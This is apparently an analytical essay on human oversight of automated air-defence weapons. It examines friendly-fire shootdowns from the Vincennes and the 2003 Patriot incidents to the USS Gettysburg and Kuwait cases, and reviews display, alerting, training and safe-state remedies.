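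The crews on 2 April already had reasons to doubt the system. Riggs had watched false missiles appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion, and once a contractor burst in and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down an F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, but nobody had told units in Kuwait. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in 2000 and 2002. But Riggs's sources said that the track on 2 April looked different from earlier false ones because it had a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on the battery itself and apparent confirmation from several radars.

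That confirmation may have been worthless. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggests that a false missile can appear when two similar radars track the same aircraft in the same operating mode. If his guess is right, other Patriot radars helped create the false track, so their agreement was not an independent check. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. He thinks there was no missile where the crew aimed, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding nothing there, locked on to White's aircraft nearby.

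The crew could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

### The F-16

In the F-16 incident, on 25 March, the pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft and the pilot mistook it for an enemy missile system. The attack damaged the battery's radar but injured nobody. The pilot chose the target and fired under direct control, so this kind of mistake does not require an automated weapon. In all three incidents, people under threat could not tell friends from enemies.

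### Were the crews or the equipment to blame?

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's team to find out how the Army had reached the point where such incidents could happen. In his request, which contains the best-known diagnosis of the shootdowns, he worried about a "lack of vigilance", a "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed and an "absolute trust in automation". He also asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

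Hawley's team spent months reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They traced the problem to the tasks that automation leaves to operators, which their 2005 primer warns about. Nobody had tested whether Patriot operators could do these tasks. Trials had shown that the software misclassified targets, but the crews' training did not include this information. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged the Army to trust the system. It trained crews through rote drills and put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, which makes his explanation more convincing than one devised after the event.

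Of Vane's three concerns, poor vigilance explains the shootdowns least well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the track, queried it and fired in time, and the crews on 2 April were on high alert. These crews were paying attention but accepted what the screen showed, so too much trust is a better explanation. The tactical director's order also suggests a poor grasp of the system's state.

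Other investigators put more weight on the equipment and the rules. Only one of the eight contributory factors listed by the British inquiry was about firing doctrine and crew training. The others included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing communications and the IFF failures at both ends. The Defense Science Board put the poor performance of encrypted IFF first, followed by weak links between air-defence systems, and then Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. In an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) examined the whole command structure and held the false classification of the Tornado and the failure to identify it as friendly directly responsible for its loss.

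Postol argued in 2003 that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was no reason to fire at any aircraft. But a rule against firing at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because the crews thought they were firing at missiles.

These explanations are compatible. The equipment produced the false labels, and Hawley explains why the crews did not catch them. They differ more over what would have prevented the deaths. The British inquiry found that an encrypted IFF reply would have stopped the system from misclassifying the Tornado. No one can be as sure that a more sceptical crew would have prevented the shootdown. Better IFF might not have saved White, though. If Hawley is right, the system was firing at a false track, and there was no aircraft there to answer a query.

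## What do other air-defence shootdowns show?

In 2003 the Patriot software reported missiles where there were none, and the crews believed it. As far as anyone outside the inquiries knows, a person decided to fire in each of four other shootdowns, so none of them shows what happens when an operator has a few seconds to veto a machine's shot. They do help test other steps in the critics' argument, because they show how crews come to misjudge what is in the air around them and whether lack of time is to blame.

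| Case | Who decided to fire | Time to decide | What the crew did not know about their system | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The ship's captain | About 3 min 40 s | An IFF query was probably still aimed at the airport | Check the aircraft's height again and hold fire |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | The launcher's operator | 10 to 45 s, depending on the account | The radar's north was wrong | Hold fire without an order |
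| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship's captain | Enough, according to investigators | IFF was failing | Ask the carrier by radio and hold fire |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Probably a fighter pilot | Unpublished | Unpublished | Identify the jets and hold fire |

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, and all 290 people on board died. The cruiser's early version of the Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key.

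The official American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with data that Aegis had recorded on tape. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and answering IFF queries with a civilian code. But one operator reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and Rogers then heard that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The inquiry concluded that, under stress, crew members had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment".

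The wrong code probably came from how the operator had set up the IFF equipment. The operator had aimed a query at the area around the airport and did not move it as the airliner flew away, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

The mistake about height is harder to explain. The ship's large screens did not show height, so the crew had to read it as a number on a small display and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts have also pointed to a change in the airliner's track number. Its old number passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up that number would have seen the American aircraft's height instead of the airliner's. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a reconstruction.

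Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. He was directing a gun battle for much of that time, so he had less than that to think. Still, someone could have read out several altitudes in a row, and the nearby frigate USS Sides had data showing the aircraft climbing. The crew did not correct the error in the time they had, because the false reports of a descent came late, as the aircraft got closer. Their problem resembles a bias in reading evidence, which more time does little to correct.

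Rogers also had good reason to fear waiting. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The crew did not shoot back, and 37 sailors died. Stress also affected the launch from the Vincennes. Newsweek reported in 1992 that an officer pressed the wrong keys 23 times before a petty officer leaned over and pressed the right ones. The shootdown prompted the Navy to fund research on training crews to make such decisions.

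### Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752. All 176 people on board died. The crew used a Tor, a short-range missile system with its radar and missiles on one vehicle. The radar finds and tracks targets automatically, but an operator chose to fire.

According to the March 2021 final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign its radar with north, so every direction on the display was wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner that had just left Tehran's international airport therefore seemed to be approaching the capital from the south-west. The operator tried to report it to the command centre, but the message did not get through, and the operator fired without a reply.

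The misalignment explains less than it seems to. Rotating a radar picture about its centre changes each object's bearing and apparent heading, but not its distance, height, speed or rate of climb. The operator still had data showing that the object was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off. A cruise missile approaching a target would normally fly low and level.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, whose force operated the Tor, said three days after the shootdown that the operator had ten seconds to decide. But in the Iranian investigators' timeline, the first launch came about 45 seconds after the radar detected the aircraft and about 20 seconds after the failed report. The operator fired a second missile roughly half a minute later. Ten seconds may be how long the operator thought was left, but Hajizadeh gave no calculation to support the figure.

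According to the Iranian investigators, an operator who could not reach the command centre had no authority to fire, so the correct response was to hold fire whatever the object was. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had permission to fire in self-defence.

A Canadian government forensic team (2021) found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but called Iran's official account misleading and superficial. It held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open to airliners while air defences were on high alert. Iran controlled the evidence from the launcher, so the claims about the alignment error, the failed message and the 45 seconds all come from a government with an interest in blaming one crew.

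### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The US Navy has published much more about the cruiser USS Gettysburg, although it redacted parts of its 152-page investigation before releasing it in December 2025. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking ships. The carrier's group had spent several hours defending itself against Houthi missiles and drones, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*.

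Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December local time), the Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute at F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. Air Force Times reports that the first missile hit its target just after the two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

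Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the captain decided to shoot and that investigators judged his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Aegis had not labelled the jets as hostile. They appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The case therefore shows that a human decision before every shot is not enough to protect friendly aircraft, but it is not evidence about automatic fire or how fast an operator can take over from a machine.

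The crew still relied too much on the accuracy of their equipment's information, according to investigators cited in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The crew expected IFF to identify any friendly aircraft, so when it showed nothing, they had less reason to think the jets were friendly.

#### What the watch did not know

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent faults in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, during which the display showed stale information or left out encrypted replies. A new team had taken over the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights, while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that nobody on the new team knew about the malfunction.

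Other sources that might have exposed the mistake were also unreliable. Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities, had been down for about three hours that evening. A radar aircraft overhead had a fault. The cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.

An invented example shows why it matters whether a crew knows about an IFF fault. Suppose that nine in ten objects approaching a carrier are friendly aircraft and the tenth is a missile. If IFF misses only 2 per cent of friendly aircraft, the probability that an object with no reply is a missile is

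0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 85%

If IFF misses half of them, the probability is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

An operator who does not know about the fault will act on the first figure. The second figure would give the crew a strong reason to ask the carrier before firing, but it would not rule out firing, since a missile could kill far more people than the two in a jet.

#### A captain without the picture

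Investigators found that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team was "unable to help him regain it". The problem had started well before the jets approached. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew had not helped plan that night's strikes on Yemen. The Aviationist quotes the finding that members of the watch team did not understand the timing of the strikes or the plan for the aircraft's return.

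When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the captain. Observers on the cruiser then began to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew was out of the loop in the human-factors sense, mostly because they had missed the planning and the changes to it, and only partly because they relied on a machine.

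Investigators did not accept lack of time as an excuse, finding that people on watch across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Whether this is fair to the captain depends on when you start counting the time. A crew that suddenly sees a low-flying missile may have less than a minute, as in the earlier example of a warship. But the strike group had sent these jets out and was bringing them back, so a watch that had followed them would have known who they were. When the jets began to look like a threat, the crew had already lost most of the time they needed to identify them.

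Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* from unofficial information before the investigation came out. He explains that Aegis automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before a missile launch and blocks the launch if a friendly reply comes back. If the reply gets lost inside the system, this last safeguard fails without anyone noticing.

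According to Eyer, one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar's coverage. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer's sources are anonymous, but his account fits the official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), which names a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser as a cause. The Navy uses this term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague may be making a mistake. The captain could have held fire without understanding every fault, but he needed to hear from someone who knew the jets were friendly.

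#### Five minutes without a ceasefire

The strike group's staff could also have stopped the cruiser from firing. Eyer describes an arrangement the Navy calls command by negation. The cruiser's captain could fire on his own authority, but the admiral and the battle watch captain, who ran the staff's watch, followed the fight and could overrule him. This is much like level 4 on Sharkey's scale, with a human crew in place of the software.

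At 11:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the watch had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times quotes the finding that the battle watch captain did not order the cruiser to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Most of that delay came after both missiles had left the ship, so an order in the third or fourth minute could have protected only the third jet or any others nearby. Investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose. The staff would have had about a minute to learn of the first launch, recognise the mistake and get an order to the cruiser. TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Here a short veto window did contribute to the failure, although the supervisors were overseeing other people.

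#### Crew or equipment?

The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction it describes in the same article. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

However, of the more than 30 American warships that took part in the fighting, only the Gettysburg is known to have shot down a friendly jet. The faults made the mistake easier to make, but other crews avoided it, through either better habits or luck. This supports the investigators' emphasis on the crew and its preparation, though few of the other ships can have faced the same combination of a change of watch, a helicopter landing and jets returning during an attack.

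### The F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets. All six crew members survived. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" but did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft, so it is unclear whether a missile battery was responsible, as in 2003.

Available reports suggest that an aircraft shot down the three US F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter, who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a similar Wall Street Journal report, based on three people who knew of the initial findings. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing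 of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single jet may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* adds that air-to-air missiles would help explain how the crews survived.

If these reports are right, a pilot fired under direct control, so there was no supervisory control to switch from. The case would resemble the F-16 attack on a Patriot radar in 2003 more than the two Patriot shootdowns. New Lines Magazine used the incident to warn about AI systems. A pilot's mistake would be weak support for that warning unless software had marked the jets as hostile for the pilot, and no public evidence shows that it had.

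Later sources confirm that friendly fire destroyed the three jets, but not what fired on them. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, lists them as friendly-fire losses. In December, Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, still attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". The public does not know whether the jets answered IFF queries, what ground controllers told the pilot, or how long the pilot had to identify three aircraft. The Kuwait case therefore can't yet count for or against the critics' argument. Neither can the F-16 that another American aircraft brought down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, because that inquiry is still open, as Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after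 ‘incorrect targeting’*.

### How often do crews get it right?

Inquiries follow accidents, so they describe cases in which crews failed. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the strike group had already made several correct decisions. An official told TWZ that the group had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones in the preceding hours.

Missile use across the wider campaign gives a rough base rate for mistaken engagements. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said that ships had fired about 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s and 20 missiles of two other types in 15 months. The two missiles that the Gettysburg fired at friendly jets are about 1 per cent of the roughly 220 fired. Because crews sometimes fire more than one missile at a target, the share of engagements that were mistaken may be closer to 2 per cent, still far below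 Patriot's 18 per cent in 2003.

These percentages depend heavily on how many friendly aircraft were overhead for each real missile, as the Patriot figures showed, so they do not measure how well the crews told friend from enemy. The better measure would be the number of mistaken shots per friendly aircraft within range, but there is little public record of crews correctly deciding not to fire. No comparable count for Kuwait's defences seems to be public, so a rate cannot yet be calculated from the three F-15Es.

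Counts of aircraft shot down also leave out mistaken attacks that fail. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship mistakenly targeted an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea, but a technical malfunction kept its missiles from reaching the drone. The crew had made the same kind of mistake as the Gettysburg's crew. Lists of known cases also vary with what their compilers include. American Homefront Project (2025) called accidental shootdowns rare and gave the Vincennes as the last one before the Gettysburg, which omits the Patriot cases.

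Studying only failures also makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose investigators found an IFF fault behind every shootdown. Whether the fault greatly increased the danger would depend on how common it was on ordinary nights:

risk with the fault / average risk = share of shootdowns with the fault / share of all nights with the fault

A night with the fault would be 100 times as dangerous as the average if 1 per cent of all nights had it, but only twice as dangerous if half did. The Navy found IFF problems across its fleet, so the fault on the Gettysburg may have been less unusual than it seems from an account of that one night. Tired crews, poor communication and low situational awareness probably also occur on many nights when nobody shoots down a friendly jet.

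Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a decision. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to estimate how likely various outcomes of historical events had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than people who had not been told, and were mostly unaware that this knowledge had influenced them. Wayne Meyer, the admiral who led the development of Aegis, made a similar point about the decision to drop the atomic bombs: "In real time things don't look so obvious" (U.S. Naval Institute, 2021). The remark also applies to a captain who has to identify a radar contact.

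Hindsight has less effect on findings that don't depend on judgement, such as the airliner's altitude, which the Vincennes tapes recorded, and the times of the Gettysburg's launches. It could more easily have influenced the finding that the Gettysburg's watch had enough information. Investigators could pick out the signs that the jets were friendly because they already knew which signs were correct, while the crew had to find them among false leads during an attack.

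The organisations that hold inquiries may also prefer some explanations to others. Eyer warns that the Navy tends to blame a "sacrificial captain", which lets it avoid awkward questions about software, training and the decision to deploy the ship. The Gettysburg investigation also criticised the strike group's staff, and the fleet commander admitted he had failed to assess the accumulated risk. But Breaking Defense describes the report as the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released that day, so outsiders cannot fully check how it divided the blame.

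A more informative study would compare mistaken engagements with correct ones by similar crews and include cases where someone stopped a wrong shot in time. The Vincennes tapes show that Aegis ships could already record such data in 1988, so the Navy may be able to make this comparison, even if it never publishes the results.

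## Can design and training make the switch faster or safer?

The crew on watch aboard the Gettysburg had time to identify the returning jets but had lost track of them. Another crew might track every aircraft and still have too few seconds to act. These failures need different remedies, which affect different parts of the time condition.

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| A log of recent changes, a clear display of the mode, reasons for each label | Shortens assessment |
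| Alerts when the software's confidence falls | Gives the first signal sooner, so more time is available |
| Handing tasks back at intervals, fewer systems per operator | The operator knows more when the emergency starts |
| Training | Shortens assessment and decision |
| A hold-fire command or automatic safe state | Reduces what the operator must understand before acting |
| Limits set in advance | Reduces how often anyone has to step in |

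### A record of what has changed

After an interruption, an operator has to find out what has changed. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes compared several ways of helping operators do this. Their 35 participants watched about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display and reported significant changes, such as a sudden descent or a turn towards their ship. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes each time.

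One group saw only the current picture, and another could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed. Two more groups saw red markers on the aircraft that had changed, one during a replay and the other all the time. The last group had a table called CHEX (Change History Explicit), in which the computer listed each significant change with its time and the aircraft's number.

People with CHEX reported every change that had happened during an interruption, taking about 10 seconds for each. People with only the current picture took 23 seconds, and those with the plain replay took 32. The replay group reported only half of the changes yet used the replay about 30 times per scenario, so operators' preferences are a poor guide to which tool works.

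Replay helped in the experiment by Sellner and colleagues, where people had to diagnose one construction robot, but with 50 aircraft on the screen, a viewer can easily watch the wrong one. Even CHEX took 10 seconds per missed change, which is all the time the operator had for the fast missile in the warship example.

The benefit also disappeared when people had more to do. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) describes an experiment in which 51 students classified aircraft, ranked the threats and fired missiles to defend a ship. Those with CHEX missed 14.9 per cent of critical changes and those without it 13.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But significantly more hostile aircraft hit the ships of the students with CHEX, who also found the work more mentally demanding. They spent only about 2 per cent of their time looking at the table, and they were more likely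 to look at a changed aircraft without noticing the change.

Workload is a more likely explanation for this result than the table's design. This version of the table listed unimportant changes as well as critical ones and made no sound, which may have made it less useful, but it did help in a second experiment, where 39 other students only had to spot changes. A missile crew might get more from such a log if one person's only job were to watch it.

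### Showing the mode and the reasons

A visual mode indicator works only if someone looks at it. In 1999, Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter reported a simulator study of unexpected mode changes in an automated cockpit. Pilots noticed more of the changes, and responded faster, when they felt a vibration than when they had only a visual cue. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks.

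A similar signal could alert a missile crew that their battery had entered automatic mode. It would not have helped the tactical director on 2 April 2003, because the batteries had been in automatic mode all along. The director needed to know what readying a launcher would do in that mode. A console could display "this launcher will fire at once" before accepting the order to ready it.

A display can also show what the machine has detected around it, so that a person can spot its mistakes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. The car's automation failed to respond to hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no alarm. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw the car's planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. Drivers with these displays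 could recognise the failure when a pedestrian had no box or the planned path ran through the pedestrian.

The boxes improved situation awareness the most, and the planned path improved trust the most. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. Only about 12 drivers used each type of display. Every driver met six failures, so they had more reason to expect trouble than most missile crews do.

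The result suggests that a battery should display the evidence behind a label. In the example of the slow "missile", the console could mark the speed as unusual for a missile and show that there was no IFF reply. The operator would then have a reason to doubt the label without searching for one. A display that mainly increases trust could do harm when the label is wrong.

Explanations also take time to read. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, supports efforts to make AI systems easier to understand but warns that the complexity they add can weaken human control. This warning is credible, given the students who did worse with CHEX. An operator with ten seconds to act may find one highlighted reading more useful than a full account of how a neural network reached its answer.

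### Warning before the failure

Software could alert the operator when its confidence falls, before it fails. This would give the operator more time to respond if the alerts were accurate.

Recent driving data suggest that such warnings are difficult to get right. *BATON* (2026), a test of software that predicts when control will pass between driver and car, reports that the best model caught 28 per cent of takeovers when limited to one false alarm per hour of driving. The median warning came 3 seconds ahead, the longest the test allowed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that a model caught 33 per cent of 308 takeovers, typically one second ahead, while giving false alarms in about 2 per cent of ordinary driving periods. A more sensitive setting caught 57 per cent but gave false alarms in 10 per cent.

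These models predict when drivers will take over, and a driver may do so even though the automation is working. Software that checks its own labels might do better or worse. But suppose an air-defence alert caught a third of wrong engagements and falsely flagged 2 per cent of correct ones. If one engagement in a hundred were wrong, the share of alerts that were genuine would be

0.01 × 0.33 / (0.01 × 0.33 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 14%

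Only about one alert in seven would be correct, and two-thirds of the wrong shots would still happen without an alert. Crews might soon learn to ignore the alerts.

Alerts triggered by falling confidence also don't help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification. The British Tornado met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the false track on 2 April had a launch point and a predicted impact. Such alerts are more promising for objects that fit no category well.

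Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, propose "graceful degradation", in which the system alerts its operator that it is compensating for a problem while it can still do so. In their example, an uncrewed boat adds engine power because seaweed has fouled its propeller, and the display shows how fast the deviation is growing. Such a display might have warned the crew of the China Airlines 747 that the autopilot was compensating for a failed engine. Cowen and Williams work for a consultancy and report no trial of the idea.

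Ranking alarms or removing unimportant ones may help an overloaded crew more than giving it extra advice. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared ranked alarms, digital procedures and AI-based decision support for operators responding to alarms. In the hardest scenario, operators with ranked alarms and paper procedures were the most likely to succeed. AI support looked promising in scenarios of low to moderate complexity.

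### Keeping the operator involved

If supervisors lose awareness because the machine does the work, giving some of the work back should help. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in a flight simulator. Participants steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor in three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group got the engine task back for 10 minutes, while in another group only people who had been monitoring poorly did.

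All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After 10 minutes of manual work, two of the groups detected significantly more failures than people whose task had stayed automated throughout. This is good evidence that a short spell of manual work can improve later monitoring, though the experiment lasted only 90 minutes and did not involve defending anyone from an attack.

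Adaptive automation can also take over tasks when a person is overloaded. In 2009, Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser had participants supervise simulated air and ground vehicles. Software began to identify targets for them only when they were missing too many changes on the display. These participants noticed more changes and felt less overloaded than people who had the same help all the time.

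A battery that used both methods would give its crew more work in quiet periods and less in busy ones. The timing would matter, because handing back a task just as an attack started would add to the crew's work when they were already busy. Each adjustment would also change who does what, so crews could lose track of which tasks were theirs. To limit that risk, operators could classify practice tracks by hand while the software kept control of the real ones.

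Giving each operator fewer systems to supervise is simpler, and it helps most when emergencies coincide. Suppose an operator has seven drones, and each has an emergency about once an hour that takes 20 seconds to resolve. If the emergencies are independent, the chance that another drone already needs attention when one begins is about 6 × 20 / 3,600, or 3 per cent. With four drones it is under 2 per cent, which is little different. But in a coordinated attack, all the emergencies may start together. The last of seven drones would then wait two minutes, and the last of four would wait one. Armed forces therefore need to base staffing on the attack they fear, because a crew large enough for an average hour may be too small for that attack.

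Hawley reports that after the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the Army tested a new coordination centre at the battalion command post, modelled on a warship's combat information centre. Its larger team would have taken over firing decisions from the usual two-person crew in a van linked to the command post. More people could check more evidence but would also need more time to share it.

### What training achieved

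After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers studied how a ship's captain worked with the tactical action officer, who helps direct the fight, when aircraft were numerous and hard to identify. They then designed displays around how experienced officers recognised and judged contacts.

In simulator tests with experienced Navy officers, teams using these displays identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive action against imminent threats. They also needed fewer messages to clarify what was happening. TADMUS also studied team training. In 1999, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported that teams who learned to change how they coordinated under stress, for instance by passing on information before a colleague asked for it, performed better than they had before the training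 and better than teams without it.

After more than ten years of research, the Navy concluded that situation awareness is the main influence on the quality of decisions, and that it depends on expertise that equipment cannot replace (summarised in Hawley and Mares, 2007, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*). It also concluded that crews need to practise situations their drills do not cover and train as teams.

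The simulator results are encouraging because they come from people trained for this kind of work, but they do not show how long the benefit lasts or how reliably it carries over to work on a ship at sea. Team training should reduce failures to speak up and share information, yet the Gettysburg's crew failed to do both 36 years after the Vincennes shootdown. One failure cannot prove the training ineffective, but it does show that the Navy had not ensured good teamwork on every ship.

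The Army's effort with Patriot went less well. Hawley's team began studying the shootdowns in 2004 and worked for about three years. It recommended better human control of the automation and much more expert crews. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) divides the necessary skill into routine expertise, for when the system works as it should, and adaptive expertise, for when it does not. Crews still need to learn the basics because adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise.

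The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot exercises to include surprises. Hawley and Mares agreed, but warned that exercises should not just repeat the false missiles of 2003, since the next failure could look different. They also wanted crews to neither trust the system blindly nor distrust it completely. A crew that doubts every label the system assigns will also hesitate over real missiles.

From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, the Army trained a unit to test new Patriot software along with the coordination centre. According to Hawley, the unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance goals. During the test, attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley writes that the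 official request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

The unit in this test had not received the training Hawley's team recommended, so the result does not show that better training is ineffective. The Army had changed the software and the command post at the same time, so the test could not isolate the effect of any one remedy. The episode does show that the Army found it hard to deliver good training, even after three deaths and several inquiries.

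In 2006, Hawley and colleagues identified three obstacles: soldiers spent too little time in training and in each job to become experts, the training was poor, and some soldiers lacked the motivation to develop as air-defence professionals. New software would not remove any of these. Hawley also notes that test officials treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of the system's performance, which made it easier to put off dealing with training problems until after a weapon had entered service.

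### Stopping without understanding

An operator who cannot work out what is wrong can still order the battery to hold fire, and designers can put that command on a single switch. They can also program a safe state that the system enters automatically when it detects a malfunction or unfamiliar surroundings. The ICRC considers such fail-safes important where human intervention is impossible or unsafe, but warns that an immediate stop can be dangerous.

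For a missile battery, the danger depends on how long the hold lasts and how long each incoming missile leaves for a launch. Suppose missiles appear at random, one every 120 seconds on average, and the battery normally fires as soon as it has a track. If the hold is longer than a missile's launch window, the average number of missiles whose whole window falls within the hold is

(length of hold − launch window) / 120

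The next table uses the windows from the warship example, 10 seconds for a fast missile and 60 seconds for a slow one. It assumes that the battery fires as soon as the hold ends.

| Length of hold | Fast missiles it can no longer stop | Slow missiles it can no longer stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0 | 0 |
| 30 s | 0.17 | 0 |
| 60 s | 0.42 | 0 |
| 120 s | 0.92 | 0.50 |

In this example, a ten-second hold lets no missiles through, but a one-minute hold against fast missiles lets at least one through about a third of the time. Holding fire is therefore a reasonable default when many friendly aircraft are flying and real missiles are rare or slow. Under heavy attack by fast missiles, it could lead to more deaths than it prevents. A single safe state fixed by the designer will be wrong in one of these conditions, so the commander needs to choose it for the conditions that day.

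Leaving a safe state can be as risky as entering it. In the F/A-18 shootdown, someone took Patriot launchers off standby, which is a kind of safe state, without realising that the system would fire at once.

Researchers have found a similar problem with AI agents that write software. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), an analysis of public incidents with these agents, argues that the state a stop button leaves behind matters more than the button. It recommends that a stop produce a lasting, visible change and that the interface separate completed actions from cancelled ones. Before a person resumes the work, the interface should also show what the agent will repeat. A missile console could likewise show which interceptors are still in flight and which engagements will restart when the hold ends.

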